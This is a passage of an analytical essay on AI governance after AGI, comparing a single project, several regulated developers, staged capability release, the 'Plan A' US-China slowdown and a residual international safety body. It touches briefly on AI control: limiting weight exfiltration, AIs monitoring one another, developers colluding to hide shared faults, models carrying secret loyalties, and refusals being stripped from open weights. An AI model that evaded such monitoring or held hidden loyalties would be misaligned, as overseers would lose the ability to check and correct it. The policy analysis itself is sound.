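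One reader on the forum LessWrong also objected to a huge windfall for founders and early investors, who in that reader's view had made the world less safe. Another pointed out that insiders could build an AI that favoured them over the other shareholders. Bostrom replied that governments could tax extreme gains more heavily, and that officials and the heads of charities also abuse their positions. That is a fair answer to someone who prefers a state project, but it does not solve the problem of insiders.

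Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. If there is only one, selling shares in a successful AGI project would give the monopoly more owners without ending it, and the company would still have no rival able to expose it. Only the version with several companies addresses Hadshar and Davidson's main concern.

### Several regulated developers

None of these proposals calls for publishing the weights of the most capable models. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that developers could need a central body's approval for any training run that would produce a significantly more capable AI. They would also require a leading developer to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and to sell other AGI projects the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) of its best one. Selling these weights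 would limit the developer's lead over competitors without giving the weights to the public.

Other writers also combine dispersal with restraint. *AI 2040: Plan A*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four others, would spread power across more companies and countries while slowing research, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Buterin wants vaccines and other protective technologies to be open source, but he expects the most powerful AI models to stay closed, and his proposals do not depend on opening them.

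Supporters and opponents of a monopoly can therefore both oppose giving terrorists AI with the skills of an expert virologist. Their disagreement is narrower: whether three or five well-guarded developers would be safer than one.

### Would several developers be safer?

Several developers might not stay separate for long. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) warns that concentration of power could be the default, because more intelligent systems need ever more compute, data and electricity, which only a few organizations can afford. Hadshar and Davidson reply that high costs lead to fewer projects, but not necessarily just one. If AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both cover their costs. This leaves room for a second company but not many, so regulators would probably have to keep blocking mergers.

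The developers could also collude, for instance by hiding a fault that they all share. Collusion works only if they all keep quiet, and any of them could profit by exposing the rest, so it is easier with two developers than with ten. But racing is harder to control with more developers. Hadshar and Davidson think governments could use regulation to prevent most of the harm from a race between Western companies, and that competition would sometimes reward safer products. No American regulator, however, could determine whether foreign rivals would race.

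Finally, somebody could capture each developer in turn. Suppose there are three, each with an independent 1% chance of capture in a given year. The chance that all three are captured in the same year is one in a million, but the chance that at least one is captured is about 3%, compared with 1% for a single project. Having three is much safer if the other two could contain a captured developer, but worse if one captured AGI could do irreversible damage before the others responded.

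The risks would not be independent, either. Three American companies would answer to the same president, who could pressure them all at once. Developers in different countries would be harder to capture together, but also harder to stop from racing.

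## The case for releasing the capability in stages

The project could release one capability at a time and learn from each release before the next, instead of making a single decision to keep or disperse everything it has built. Under this approach, called staged diffusion, each step in widening access depends on conditions such as tested defences. The project could release most of what an AGI can do, such as translating contracts or teaching chemistry to schoolchildren, while still withholding the few capabilities that could be used to kill people on a large scale.

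### The procedure

A project would go roughly as follows:

1. Rank the AGI's capabilities by how much harm someone could do with each.
2. Give each risky capability first to the people who would have to defend against its misuse.
3. Test their defences, preferably by hiring somebody to attack them.
4. If the defences hold, let a larger group use the capability, and test again.
5. If they fail, stop, and withdraw access where that is still possible.
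6. Keep the most dangerous tier back until there is a defence worth testing.

The main reason to release the capability in stages is to test whether society's defences are good enough. In the earlier example with invented numbers, waiting was better than publishing immediately only because such a test would be available. The project can't run all of the test in its own laboratory, because the result depends on things like how quickly hospitals install software updates. A small release provides some of this evidence at much lower risk than a large one.

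### Which steps the project can take back

A project can limit a release by user, capability, form of access or model age. The last column of the table is an inference from how each limit works.

| What the project widens | Narrow stage | Wide stage | Can the project go back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | A few vetted organizations | Anyone with an account | Yes, by closing accounts, but people keep what they have learned |
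| Capabilities | A version that refuses dangerous requests | A version that answers them | Yes, while the project hosts the model |
| Form of access | A hosted service | Licensed copies, then open weights | Yes for a hosted service, doubtful for licensed copies, no for open weights |
| Age of model | Models several years old | The newest model | It depends on the form of access |

The form of access matters most. A licence can require a customer to delete its copy, but the project can't easily check that no other copy exists. Publishing the weights also undoes any limit on capabilities. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) points out that a small team with the weights can often remove a model's safeguards cheaply. A careful project would therefore admit more users, and then relax the model's refusals, while it still hosted the model, and would release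 copies only after that.

Even releasing the capability as a hosted service is not fully reversible, because customers may have trained their own models on its answers by the time the project withdraws it. The project does have some chance of noticing such training.

### Adaptation buffers

Staged diffusion also works only for a limited time, because a capability gets cheaper to reproduce every year. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. If costs kept falling at that rate, a model that cost $10 billion to train would cost $10 million six years later. Pilz, Heim and Brown describe two effects of this trend in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. More people can afford any given level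 of performance, and each of them can also afford better performance than before. So the leader may stay ahead while many others reach the level it recently passed.

The policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer", during which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she responds to Hendrycks and colleagues, who want to keep the most dangerous models away from terrorists. Toner shares their fear of terrorists with AI but thinks trying to deny them a capability indefinitely is the wrong goal.

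Toner's argument depends on whether a policy is trying to control the frontier or a fixed level of capability. Governments can hope to watch the frontier, because training the best model currently takes a huge cluster of chips. But a terrorist only needs a model good enough to help a novice attack a power grid, and that level gets cheaper to reach over time. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that nuclear nonproliferation has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck.

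Toner sees two ways to lengthen a buffer. One is to delay the spread of the capability, for instance by keeping new models private for some months or years. The other is to see the danger coming sooner. In 2025 she thought AI companies' own tests were already a clear warning that models would soon help novices make known pathogens, so the time to prepare had begun.

Toner was writing about a world with many developers. A single project should get a longer buffer if everyone else is legally barred from training a comparable model, and it would also learn of new dangers first. But the ban will get harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. I think this is a serious problem for anyone who wants to keep the monopoly indefinitely to prevent misuse, because the extra time it provides does little good unless someone uses it to build defences.

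Buffers may also be too short. Toner says she would not like the world's chances if AI advanced so fast that several new threats arrived within a few years. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly made models already released to the public much better at hacking. She is less hopeful that adaptation would help with loss of control, because people have long experience with dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

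### What to do with the time

Bernardi and colleagues sort the possible defences against harm from AI by where they act in a chain of events: someone develops a capability, others get access to it, somebody uses it dangerously, the use succeeds, and damage follows. Staged release acts at the second step, when others get access. Societal adaptation, as they call it, acts later in the chain and takes the spread of the capability as given.

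Their example is a criminal who has an AI write convincing emails to trick a company's staff into giving away passwords. The company could avoid some attacks by making staff contact details harder to find. It could defend against the rest by training staff to recognize such emails and restricting who can open sensitive files. It could also limit the damage from a successful attack by keeping false documents on its servers, so the thief wouldn't know which to trust. A project that tests only how well a society can defend against attacks will underestimate how well the society can cope, or miss that the society has no plan for recovery.

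### Software flaws, from first test to open weights

Suppose the project's AGI can find serious flaws in almost any program. The numbers in what follows are invented.

The project first splits the capability into parts. The ability to find and repair software flaws is fairly safe to share with whoever maintains the software. The ability to write a working attack is more dangerous, and the ability to write one against a power station's controls belongs in the highest-risk tier.

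The project then runs the model for defenders, the people who maintain operating systems, browsers and industrial software, and the model finds 10,000 flaws. After a year the defenders have repaired 90% of them, but only 70% of machines have the updates. That closes 63% of the openings (0.9 × 0.7) and leaves 37%. The repairs can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. Once a repair is released, defenders therefore have limited time to update the remaining machines before attackers can exploit the flaw.

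Next, an independent team tests copies of real hospital and water systems by attacking them with the full model, including the part that writes attacks. The systems pass if the team interrupts service no more than once in 20 attempts and the operator restores it within a day. The project publishes this standard before the test.

Suppose the water companies pass and the small hospitals fail, because nobody at the hospitals has the job of installing updates. The project keeps serving the defenders it already has but admits no new customers. Public money goes to the hospitals, and a year later they pass too.

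Now the project can sell a hosted service that finds flaws in software, first to vetted security firms and later to any business that can show it owns the code. The project still blocks requests to write attacks. If investigators trace a break-in to a customer, the project closes the account and checks what else that customer asked for.

The last steps are much harder. Licensed copies could go to a few security firms once the hosted service had run for some time without a serious incident. But if the project released the weights openly, someone would remove the refusals, and then everybody could use the model to write attacks. The project therefore can't publish this model and also hold back its top tier. It would have to publish a different model that never learned to attack industrial controls, or wait until defences could withstand everything this one can do.

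Before an older model is released, a newer private model could help by searching for all the software flaws the older one might find. Toner thinks this kind of defence can work to some extent in some cases, but only as part of a wider effort. It is also easier for software than for biology, since nobody can send a fix to every human body after a model learns to design viruses.

### What developers have done so far

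OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI set its own criteria for widening access, but two Brown University graduates had already published their own replica in August, so the last stage gave the public little that it couldn't already get.

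Meta had less success with a restricted release of its Llama model. It gave licensed copies to researchers on request, but Bernardi and colleagues note that the model appeared online a week later. This in effect made the weights open, although no one had decided to open them.

The restrictions of 2026, such as OpenAI's on GPT-6 Cyber, begin at a much earlier stage of release. Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos model from general access, and Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium* raised the possibility that it would never become generally available. Most people were waiting for permission to use the model at all, rather than for its weights, as they had with GPT-2.

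Interconnects also suggests that if companies can't even rent the best models, they have more reason to pool their money and train an open one, perhaps for a tenth of what each would pay alone. So releasing the capability very slowly could encourage the independent development that staging was meant to prevent, unless a ban stops it.

### Leaks, and who sets the pace

Llama and the GPT-2 replica suggest that a project should expect each stage to leak into the next. Before it licenses copies to ten firms, it should ask whether society could cope if the weights were on the internet within a week, as well as whether the firms are trustworthy. If society couldn't cope, the model should stay on the project's own machines. Progress would be slower than the procedure seems to promise, but a hosted service can provide most of its benefit without giving anyone a copy.

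A harder objection to answer is that the project holding the capability also decides when the public is ready for it. The project designs the tests, has the best information about the results and loses power with every stage it approves, so it might delay too long. It could also rush a profitable product through. Outside testers and pass marks fixed in advance would help.

Buterin has made a similar proposal for slowing AI down, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. People who disagree about the danger would agree now on which events would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%. Each side could accept this because each expects events to prove it right. A project could use the same method for release, with sceptics and optimists agreeing on the tests before either knows the results. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone would honour such an agreement,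 because developers have rushed past many supposed red lines before.

### AI 2040: Plan A

Another answer is for no single party to hold the capability. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) describes year by year how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It is a recommendation, and the organization stresses that it is not a prediction.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a plan that begins with a deal between the two governments. They would track down existing chips, control the supply of new ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that each side could inspect. The planners think China could hide about 1.5% of its chips. Companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek would still train and sell models, but only below a ceiling on capability. From the early 2030s both countries would raise the ceiling at the same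 time and by the same amount, and people everywhere could use the resulting models.

In the mid-2030s, AI capability would be deliberately held at about the level of the best human experts. Vast numbers of these AIs would then work on alignment for several years. Nobody would have to trust them fully, because their data centres would have such slow outside connections that copying the weights out would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries would monitor them.

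If the alignment work succeeded, perhaps around 2040, governments would give AI control of what the plan calls the "sovereignty layer". A president would still run ordinary policy, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and would refuse to fire them for someone attempting a coup. This is a strange way for staged diffusion to end, because no human would hold the most dangerous powers. It also makes the plan depend completely on knowing that the AI is trustworthy. After the handover, the AIs could take as long as they needed to make superintelligence safe.

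Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, explains the reasoning in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He wants several companies in several countries to have roughly equal AI, because whoever controls a uniquely powerful army of AIs would eventually control everything. Each country would regulate its own companies, with no global regulator.

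Companies would also have to publish their research, including how they train their models, though customers' conversations would stay private. Kokotajlo compares this to listing ingredients on food. Outsiders could check the models for secret loyalties, and developers who had fallen behind could catch up. *Total research transparency would be nice* calls this openness the main way to decide the rules, since everyone could see a risky experiment and argue about it.

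Computing power would keep growing during the slowdown, so a race that resumed afterwards would be faster than the one the deal had stopped. The plan therefore includes ways to destroy the new chips if the deal collapses. Each country might hold a switch that disables the other's data centres. Or the United States could build its data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where each could destroy the other's without starting a world war.

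Unlike the usual staged release, Plan A would limit how far insiders can get ahead of the public. If a single project stops its releases at an early stage, the public stays there while the project's own AI keeps improving. Under Plan A, the same capability ceiling would apply to insiders. Some gap would remain, because the consortium of governments would make its public models bad at AI research.

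Economic power would also have to spread. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37, and everyone receives a dividend from the AI economy. Kokotajlo says the authors' estimates of the chance that governments will do something like Plan A range from about 5% to 20%. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if they do.

### Criticisms of Plan A

The most relevant criticism is that the plan has stages but no procedure for choosing them. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* examines a scene in which a Chinese company discovers how to make AI learn on the job. Chinese regulators think this is fine and American ones don't, so the two presidents threaten each other until they agree on a ban. The post objects that treaties exist to replace such bargaining, and that neither country would let the other wreck its economy without first agreeing how to settle disputes.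 One of the plan's authors replied that they would welcome a better procedure, and that even a loose deal is better than none. That is a reasonable defence of the plan as a whole, but it doesn't settle who would decide when to raise the ceiling.

*Is it Actually a Deal?* also raises concerns about surveillance. The plan would ban new advanced open-weight models, so people would have to use AI on monitored computers. It would reserve the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for consumers who want a guarantee that nobody keeps their data. The cap for use without that guarantee is 100 billion, a million times as much. Ramez Naam, whom Zvi quotes, thinks the proposals violate at least the spirit of the American constitutional protections for speech and against searches. The author who replied said the plan would still work without the ban and with much more private use. If so, the plan should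 probably drop the ban and allow more private use.

Other critics disagree about how dangerous AI is. The economist Maxwell Tabarrok asks what anyone could have learned about making Mythos safe by pausing in 2023. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, answers that it calls for moving quickly to AI as capable as top human experts and pausing only then. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a shutdown, thinks people working with such AIs would probably settle on wrong answers about alignment and go ahead anyway, but he allows that the attempt might produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop. Buterin says he doesn't know whether superintelligence is close. He would side with the plan's opponents if he were confident that AI was a normal technology, and move closer to its supporters if he expected superintelligence by 2030.

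Openness also has critics. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that published research could lead someone to an algorithm efficient enough to run superintelligence on modest hardware, which no data-centre inspector would find. The commenter wanted researchers to need security clearance. Someone replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. Another commenter would put less effort into slowing the research and more into restricting the supply of chips, which might gain 15 to 30 years.

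### A last stage that never comes

A staged release can stall even if everyone is honest. If it has six steps and each has a 90% chance of approval, the chance of completing all six is about 53%, assuming a refusal is final. Real projects could try again, as the hospitals did, but the people running them may also prefer to stop partway and keep the power they have at that stage.

Plan A has some protection against this. Kokotajlo says the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved, but Astral Codex Ten gives reasons to finish within a decade or two. Agreements break down (the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years), and cheaper training eventually makes cheating easy. The participants would therefore have their own reasons to end the pause. A single project would face less of this pressure the more secure its monopoly was.

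A charter could make wider access the default. Access to a hosted model would widen on a fixed date unless outside testers confirmed that a particular defence had failed, and the project would have to say what would count as repairing it. The same rule would be reckless for open weights, because they would be released even if the defences weren't ready by the deadline, and the release couldn't be reversed. It may be right to keep a few capabilities, such as designing a pandemic virus, from ever reaching the last stage, and the project could still release nearly everything else.

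## The case for keeping only the safety functions

Staged release sorts what the project has built by how dangerous it is, while another proposal sorts the project's activities by purpose. The project would stop selling AI, developing weapons and serving governments' political aims, and would keep only the work that prevents catastrophe. Others would take over the rest, overseen by the safety body that remains. Plan A's split between the nuclear missiles and ordinary policy is similar. Governments similarly kept a small body to oversee Intelsat's public obligations when they privatized it.

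Keeping only the safety functions appeals to people who fear a race, because the ban on unlicensed training stays in place, and to people who fear concentrated power, because the remaining body has no customers and no army. Whether the proposal can satisfy both groups depends largely on whether that body needs its own AGI.

### What the body would have to do

Tracking chips requires only inspectors and laws. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out a detailed plan. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared building. Governments would update a register of these clusters every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.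 Tracking is easier because so few companies can make the chips. The MIRI Technical Governance Team points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the processors, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can build. Existing agencies could do some of the work. IFP, an American policy institute, wants the US export control bureau to track chip sales.

Inspecting training runs also depends mainly on people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) proposes a ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP. Anyone planning a smaller run above 10^22 FLOP would have to submit the code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The inspectors might want AI to help them read the code, but they would not need the best AI in the world.

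Licensing is harder because someone has to know which models are dangerous, and that changes over time. The body would need to test new models, but it could do this on monitored machines without owning a model as capable as the applicant's.

Incident response is the function most likely to need the most capable AI. If criminals attack a power grid with an AGI, the defenders may need a comparable system. They could borrow one from a licensed developer, if the developer was willing and had not caused the incident.

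An illegal project is easier to stop before it has trained an AGI, because police can stop it by seizing its chips. Once it has an AGI, it can copy the weights elsewhere and use the AGI to defend itself. So the earlier the body detects illegal projects, the less AI it needs to stop them.

Scher and colleagues want to halt development before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research. They warn that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones. If a project had already succeeded, its residual safety body would already have such a model, and would have to delete it, lock it away or use it.

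### Safe and dangerous activities in 1946

American officials considered a similar division for atomic energy. In 1946 a committee chaired by Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, took advice from a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. The State Department published their plan as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. It proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority run the dangerous activities and that nations and companies be free to carry on the safe ones.

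The consultants identified three problems in making a bomb: obtaining raw materials, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235, and turning these into a weapon. They classed an activity as dangerous if it helped solve any of the three, either as it stood or after subtle changes. This included even uranium mining, along with enrichment, plutonium production and research on atomic explosives.

Medical tracers and small research reactors were safe. Power reactors were a more marginal case. They could run on "denatured" fuel, which contains an additive that makes it unsuitable for bombs. The consultants estimated that anyone who diverted this fuel might need two or three years to make a few weapons. But the Authority would first have to make the fuel in plants that also generated power, so about half of all atomic power would remain an international monopoly.

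They rejected a total monopoly because it would be "hard to live under". Needless restrictions would irritate people and weaken support for the necessary ones. Experts outside the Authority would also help keep it from becoming inbred.

They were equally opposed to relying on inspection alone. It is much easier to notice an illegal mine than to prove that a legal one is secretly supplying a bomb factory. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any other mine would be a warning sign. They also thought that people who did the work would make better inspectors than people who only inspected. They wrote that the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed." The Authority would even do research on atomic explosives, because it could not otherwise tell which activities had become dangerous.

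Their plan is an awkward precedent for a body that only monitors, because the Authority would have given up the harmless work and kept the dangerous work. The equivalent for AI would be a body that still trained the most advanced models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that some people have proposed an international monopoly of this kind.

AI also has no good equivalent of denatured fuel. The consultants wanted safe activities to be physically incapable of contributing to a bomb, whatever the operator intended. A model that refuses dangerous requests does not meet that standard, because someone with the weights can often remove the refusals cheaply. Even denatured uranium was less safe than it sounded, and scientists who commented on the State Department report felt they had to correct the public's misunderstanding.

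Nobody knows whether the division would have worked, because governments never created the Authority, either in this form or as revised in the Baruch Plan.

### Restricting only AI research

MacAskill would restrict certain capabilities instead of facilities. In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, he proposes giving an international project a much narrower monopoly than in his main design. It would cover only training runs that both exceed a compute limit and are meant to produce AI that could automate AI research, design chips or create something like an engineered pathogen. Companies could train large models for other purposes.

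"Differential" development means influencing which technologies arrive first. Governments would use grants, prizes and advance purchase commitments to speed up AI for forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation and treaty negotiation. MacAskill calls these abilities "artificial wisdom" and would like people to have them before the more dangerous systems arrive. Countries outside the project would also have less reason to race if they could use these tools.

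He singles out AI research because he thinks most of the other dangers follow from automating it, which would start an intelligence explosion and could turn a small lead into a decisive one.

Governments could require permission for every large training run, or they could just outlaw producing a model with forbidden abilities. MacAskill considers requiring permission more restrictive but less risky. Either way, few companies could afford such runs, so the project could test each model several times during training and place supervisors inside the company. He doesn't think the law needs an exact list of forbidden capabilities, since governments ban financial fraud without listing every form of it.

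He admits that the rules might miss a dangerous capability, or that somebody might turn a permitted model into a forbidden one with further training. A reader of the proposal also thought it would be hard to define AI that can do AI research. Much of AI research is programming, for example, and companies want AI that programs well. A rule strict enough to prevent automated AI research might therefore ban the best commercial coding assistants, while a looser rule might not prevent much of that research.

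If a project had already succeeded, this division would also let it keep the capability that produces all the others. By MacAskill's reasoning, the project could give up nearly all its products and still be the most powerful organization in the world. To avoid this, the project would have to stop using the capability as well as prevent others from using it.

### The Pre-Training Project

One suggestion in the online discussion of Hadshar and Davidson's paper is to divide the work by stage of production. Pre-training is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns general patterns from huge amounts of data. A single "Pre-Training Project" would only pre-train the model, test it for catastrophic risks, and do any further training those two jobs required. More than five companies would adapt the model, build products and sell access.

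The project could not charge the public monopoly prices or spend the profits on lobbying, because it would have no retail business. Western developers would not race to pre-train larger models, because only the project could pre-train them. The suggestion leaves open whether anyone could reliably hold the project to these limits. It also does not prevent a race with other countries.

Further training can also make a model more capable, so the companies might race at that stage. Scher and colleagues would cap further training of existing models separately, at 10^23 FLOP. The companies would need either copies of the weights, which thieves could steal, or a way to adapt the model on the project's machines, which would leave them dependent on the project. If the base model had a secret loyalty, every company's product could inherit it.

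The suggestion also lets the project make AI agents for its own research. MacAskill considers this capability the most dangerous, and the public would rarely deal with the project that had it. Close monitoring would be essential, and the companies could do some of it, much as rival developers would.

### Prohibiting without building

The Coalition Technical Body in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement comes closest to doing only safety work. It would track chips, review training runs and test models, but would not develop any models itself. It would answer to an Executive Council, made up at first of the United States and China. In an emergency, the body's director could change the compute limits for 30 days, after which the change would need the Council's approval. Both countries could veto the body's decisions.

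The earlier If Anyone Builds It draft would let a 15-member council order an inspection of a suspected site by majority vote. The later draft requires the Council to agree unanimously, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. This makes both countries more likely to join, but it also makes the body less likely to catch them cheating.

Neither body would have forces of its own. If sanctions and diplomacy failed, member states could sabotage an illegal project, seize its chips or bomb it. They would have to explain publicly what they were attacking and stop once the threat was over.

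Even this limited body would end up deciding which ideas computer scientists may pursue, as well as counting chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that once took 10^24 FLOP to train would take about 4 × 10^21 five years later (10^24 divided by 3^5, or 243), which is below the 10^22 limit at which monitoring begins. They would therefore also ban research that makes training more efficient. Governments would interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in some organizations to enforce the ban.

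The halt is supposed to end eventually, and one condition Scher and colleagues suggest for ending it is the creation of a cautious global AI project under international monitoring. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) objects that states may not want to create such a project, because it could become powerful compared with any single member state. The safety body would then have only postponed the problem of the single project.

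### Too weak to enforce, or too strong to check

A body that can stop any rival from building AGI may have nearly all the power it was supposed to give up. It could refuse a licence to a company that supports the opposition, or declare another country's military research illegal. This could give it enormous influence over companies and governments, even if it sold nothing and governed no one.

A body without such power may accomplish little. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found nine dedicated AI regulators. Five of them, including Britain's AI Security Institute, have no enforcement powers. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the European AI Office can act on what it finds. These examples show what governments have been willing to create so far, but they don't rule out a strong body, because none of these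 was set up to police a ban on AGI.

Scher and colleagues answer the worry about authoritarianism by arguing that the alternative is worse, because they think that without an agreement, somewhere between one and ten people might control an aligned superintelligence. That is a good reply when nobody has built one, but it is weaker if the safety body inherits an AGI from a successful project, because its directors could then be those one to ten people.

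*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power is not a catastrophe by itself, and that a person predicting catastrophe must also explain why the means of correcting that power would fail. Member states can correct a body of inspectors by recalling its director or cutting off its funding, but they might be unable to do either to a body with the world's only AGI. Most of the proposed safeguards are meant to keep such corrections possible.

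One option is to leave enforcement to member states, as the MIRI drafts do. The body then has less power to abuse, but powerful states are unlikely to face punishment and may punish others unfairly. Scher and colleagues would have the Council review each attack, but the Council decides by consensus, so if the United States attacked a lawful data centre, it could block a finding against itself.

Shared keys would require several parties to agree before the body could do anything drastic. Suppose, for illustration, that each keyholder independently approves a justified action 90% of the time and an abusive one 5% of the time. Requiring more keyholders to agree would then block more abusive actions, but also more justified ones.

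| Who must agree | Justified action goes ahead | Abusive action goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One keyholder | 90% | 5% |
| Any two of three | 97.2% | 0.7% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.01% |

Requiring any two of three keyholders to agree prevents more abuse and blocks fewer justified actions than relying on one keyholder. Requiring all three to agree prevents almost all abuse but blocks over a quarter of justified actions. The advantage over a single keyholder shrinks if the keyholders share allies or rely on the same misleading evidence.

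Keyholders whom every major power trusts are also hard to find. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building the rules into AI chips, which would check compliance without revealing what their owners were doing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that such chips could help verify that nobody was developing frontier AI outside a shared project. People would still have to agree on the rules and on who could change them.

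The body could also restrict itself to narrow models. A system that only detects unusual electricity use would be very useful for finding secret data centres but of little use for a coup. Narrow models work much less well for enforcement than for detection, because a model that can disable any illegal data centre can probably disable a legal one.

Outside audits and separate budgets would make abuse easier to notice. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, by Hastings-Woodhouse, recommends a board with legal authority to block new training runs, and a risk-measurement team that is separate from the people managing the risks. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) suggests expiry dates on any authority given to AI, and independent overseers who can compel evidence. The auditors would need money that the safety body could not cut. The safety body would have no products to sell, so it would depend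 on contributions from its members. Members could restrain it by withholding those contributions, but a member under investigation could also do this to stop the investigation.

### A secret training site

Suppose a country has hidden 100,000 H100 chips, worth roughly $3 billion at 2025 prices, and is using them to train a model with 10^27 FLOP. If the chips run at half their maximum speed, training will take about 234 days. On day 100, satellite images show heat coming from an unregistered warehouse.

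A weak body follows the procedure in Scher and colleagues' draft. The country has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain the heat. If the United States and China then agree to an inspection, the country must open the site within 24 hours. Inspectors could be inside by about day 110, with four months to spare. If the country refuses, sanctions may not work within four months, but member states still have time to destroy the chips.

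If the warehouse is in China or the United States, however, the host vetoes the inspection. The other power can still act alone, since the draft does not require the Council's prior approval, but bombing a nuclear power's data centre could start a war. The weak body can probably stop a small country but can do little more than provide evidence against a large one.

A strong body has its own AGI, which finds the site on day 20 by comparing shipping records with electricity use. It breaks into the site's network and disables the chips that afternoon, whichever country they are in.

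But suppose the AGI monitors 1,000 large data centres, one of which is illegal. If it always flags the illegal one and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will raise about 11 alarms, ten of them false. A body that inspects each site before acting would waste ten visits, but one that acts on every alarm would shut down ten lawful data centres, which some hospitals and banks may depend on. A dishonest director could also shut down a rival government's data centre and call it a mistake.

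A compromise would separate finding suspicious sites from shutting them down. The body would use narrow AI to find them, and any two of three keyholders could freeze a site's chips for three days. During that time, the body would ask a court for access, as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* suggested for suspected atomic plants. Only member states could order a permanent shutdown. A mistaken freeze would do some harm, but much less than a mistaken bombing.

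The freeze requires chips with a built-in lock, and anyone planning a secret site would look for chips without one. The freeze also has to happen before training ends. By day 235 the country could have copies of the weights in several other places, and seizing the warehouse would not recover them. The body would then need a comparable AGI of its own or help from someone who had one.

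## Would others be able and willing to race again?

Ending a monopoly restarts a race only if other developers want to race and have the means. A country might want AGI but have too few chips to build it, while a company split off from the project might have everything it needed but no reason to hurry.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a simple model of why developers would cut safety to be first. There are n teams. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

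A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the others. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is small, a team gains more by cutting safety than by being skilled.

Suppose team A has capability 0.8, team B has 0.6, each knows both numbers, and enmity is 0.5. If A chose full safety, B could win with any safety level below 0.8. Winning could then be worth almost 0.8 to B, while letting A win would be worth only 0.5. So A has to cut its safety to stay ahead, and B threatens to cut further, until A's safety is down to 0.4. B would then have to go below 0.2 to win, which would be worth less than 0.2 to B, while letting A win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. A therefore wins,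 with a 60% chance of disaster.

If A leads by ∆, B gives up when s − ∆ = s(1 − e), so A's safety is s = ∆/e, or 1 if ∆ is larger than e.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know less. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team chooses s = µ/(en). If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1). In both cases, s is capped at 1. The table gives the chance of disaster from their formulas when µ = 1.

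| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

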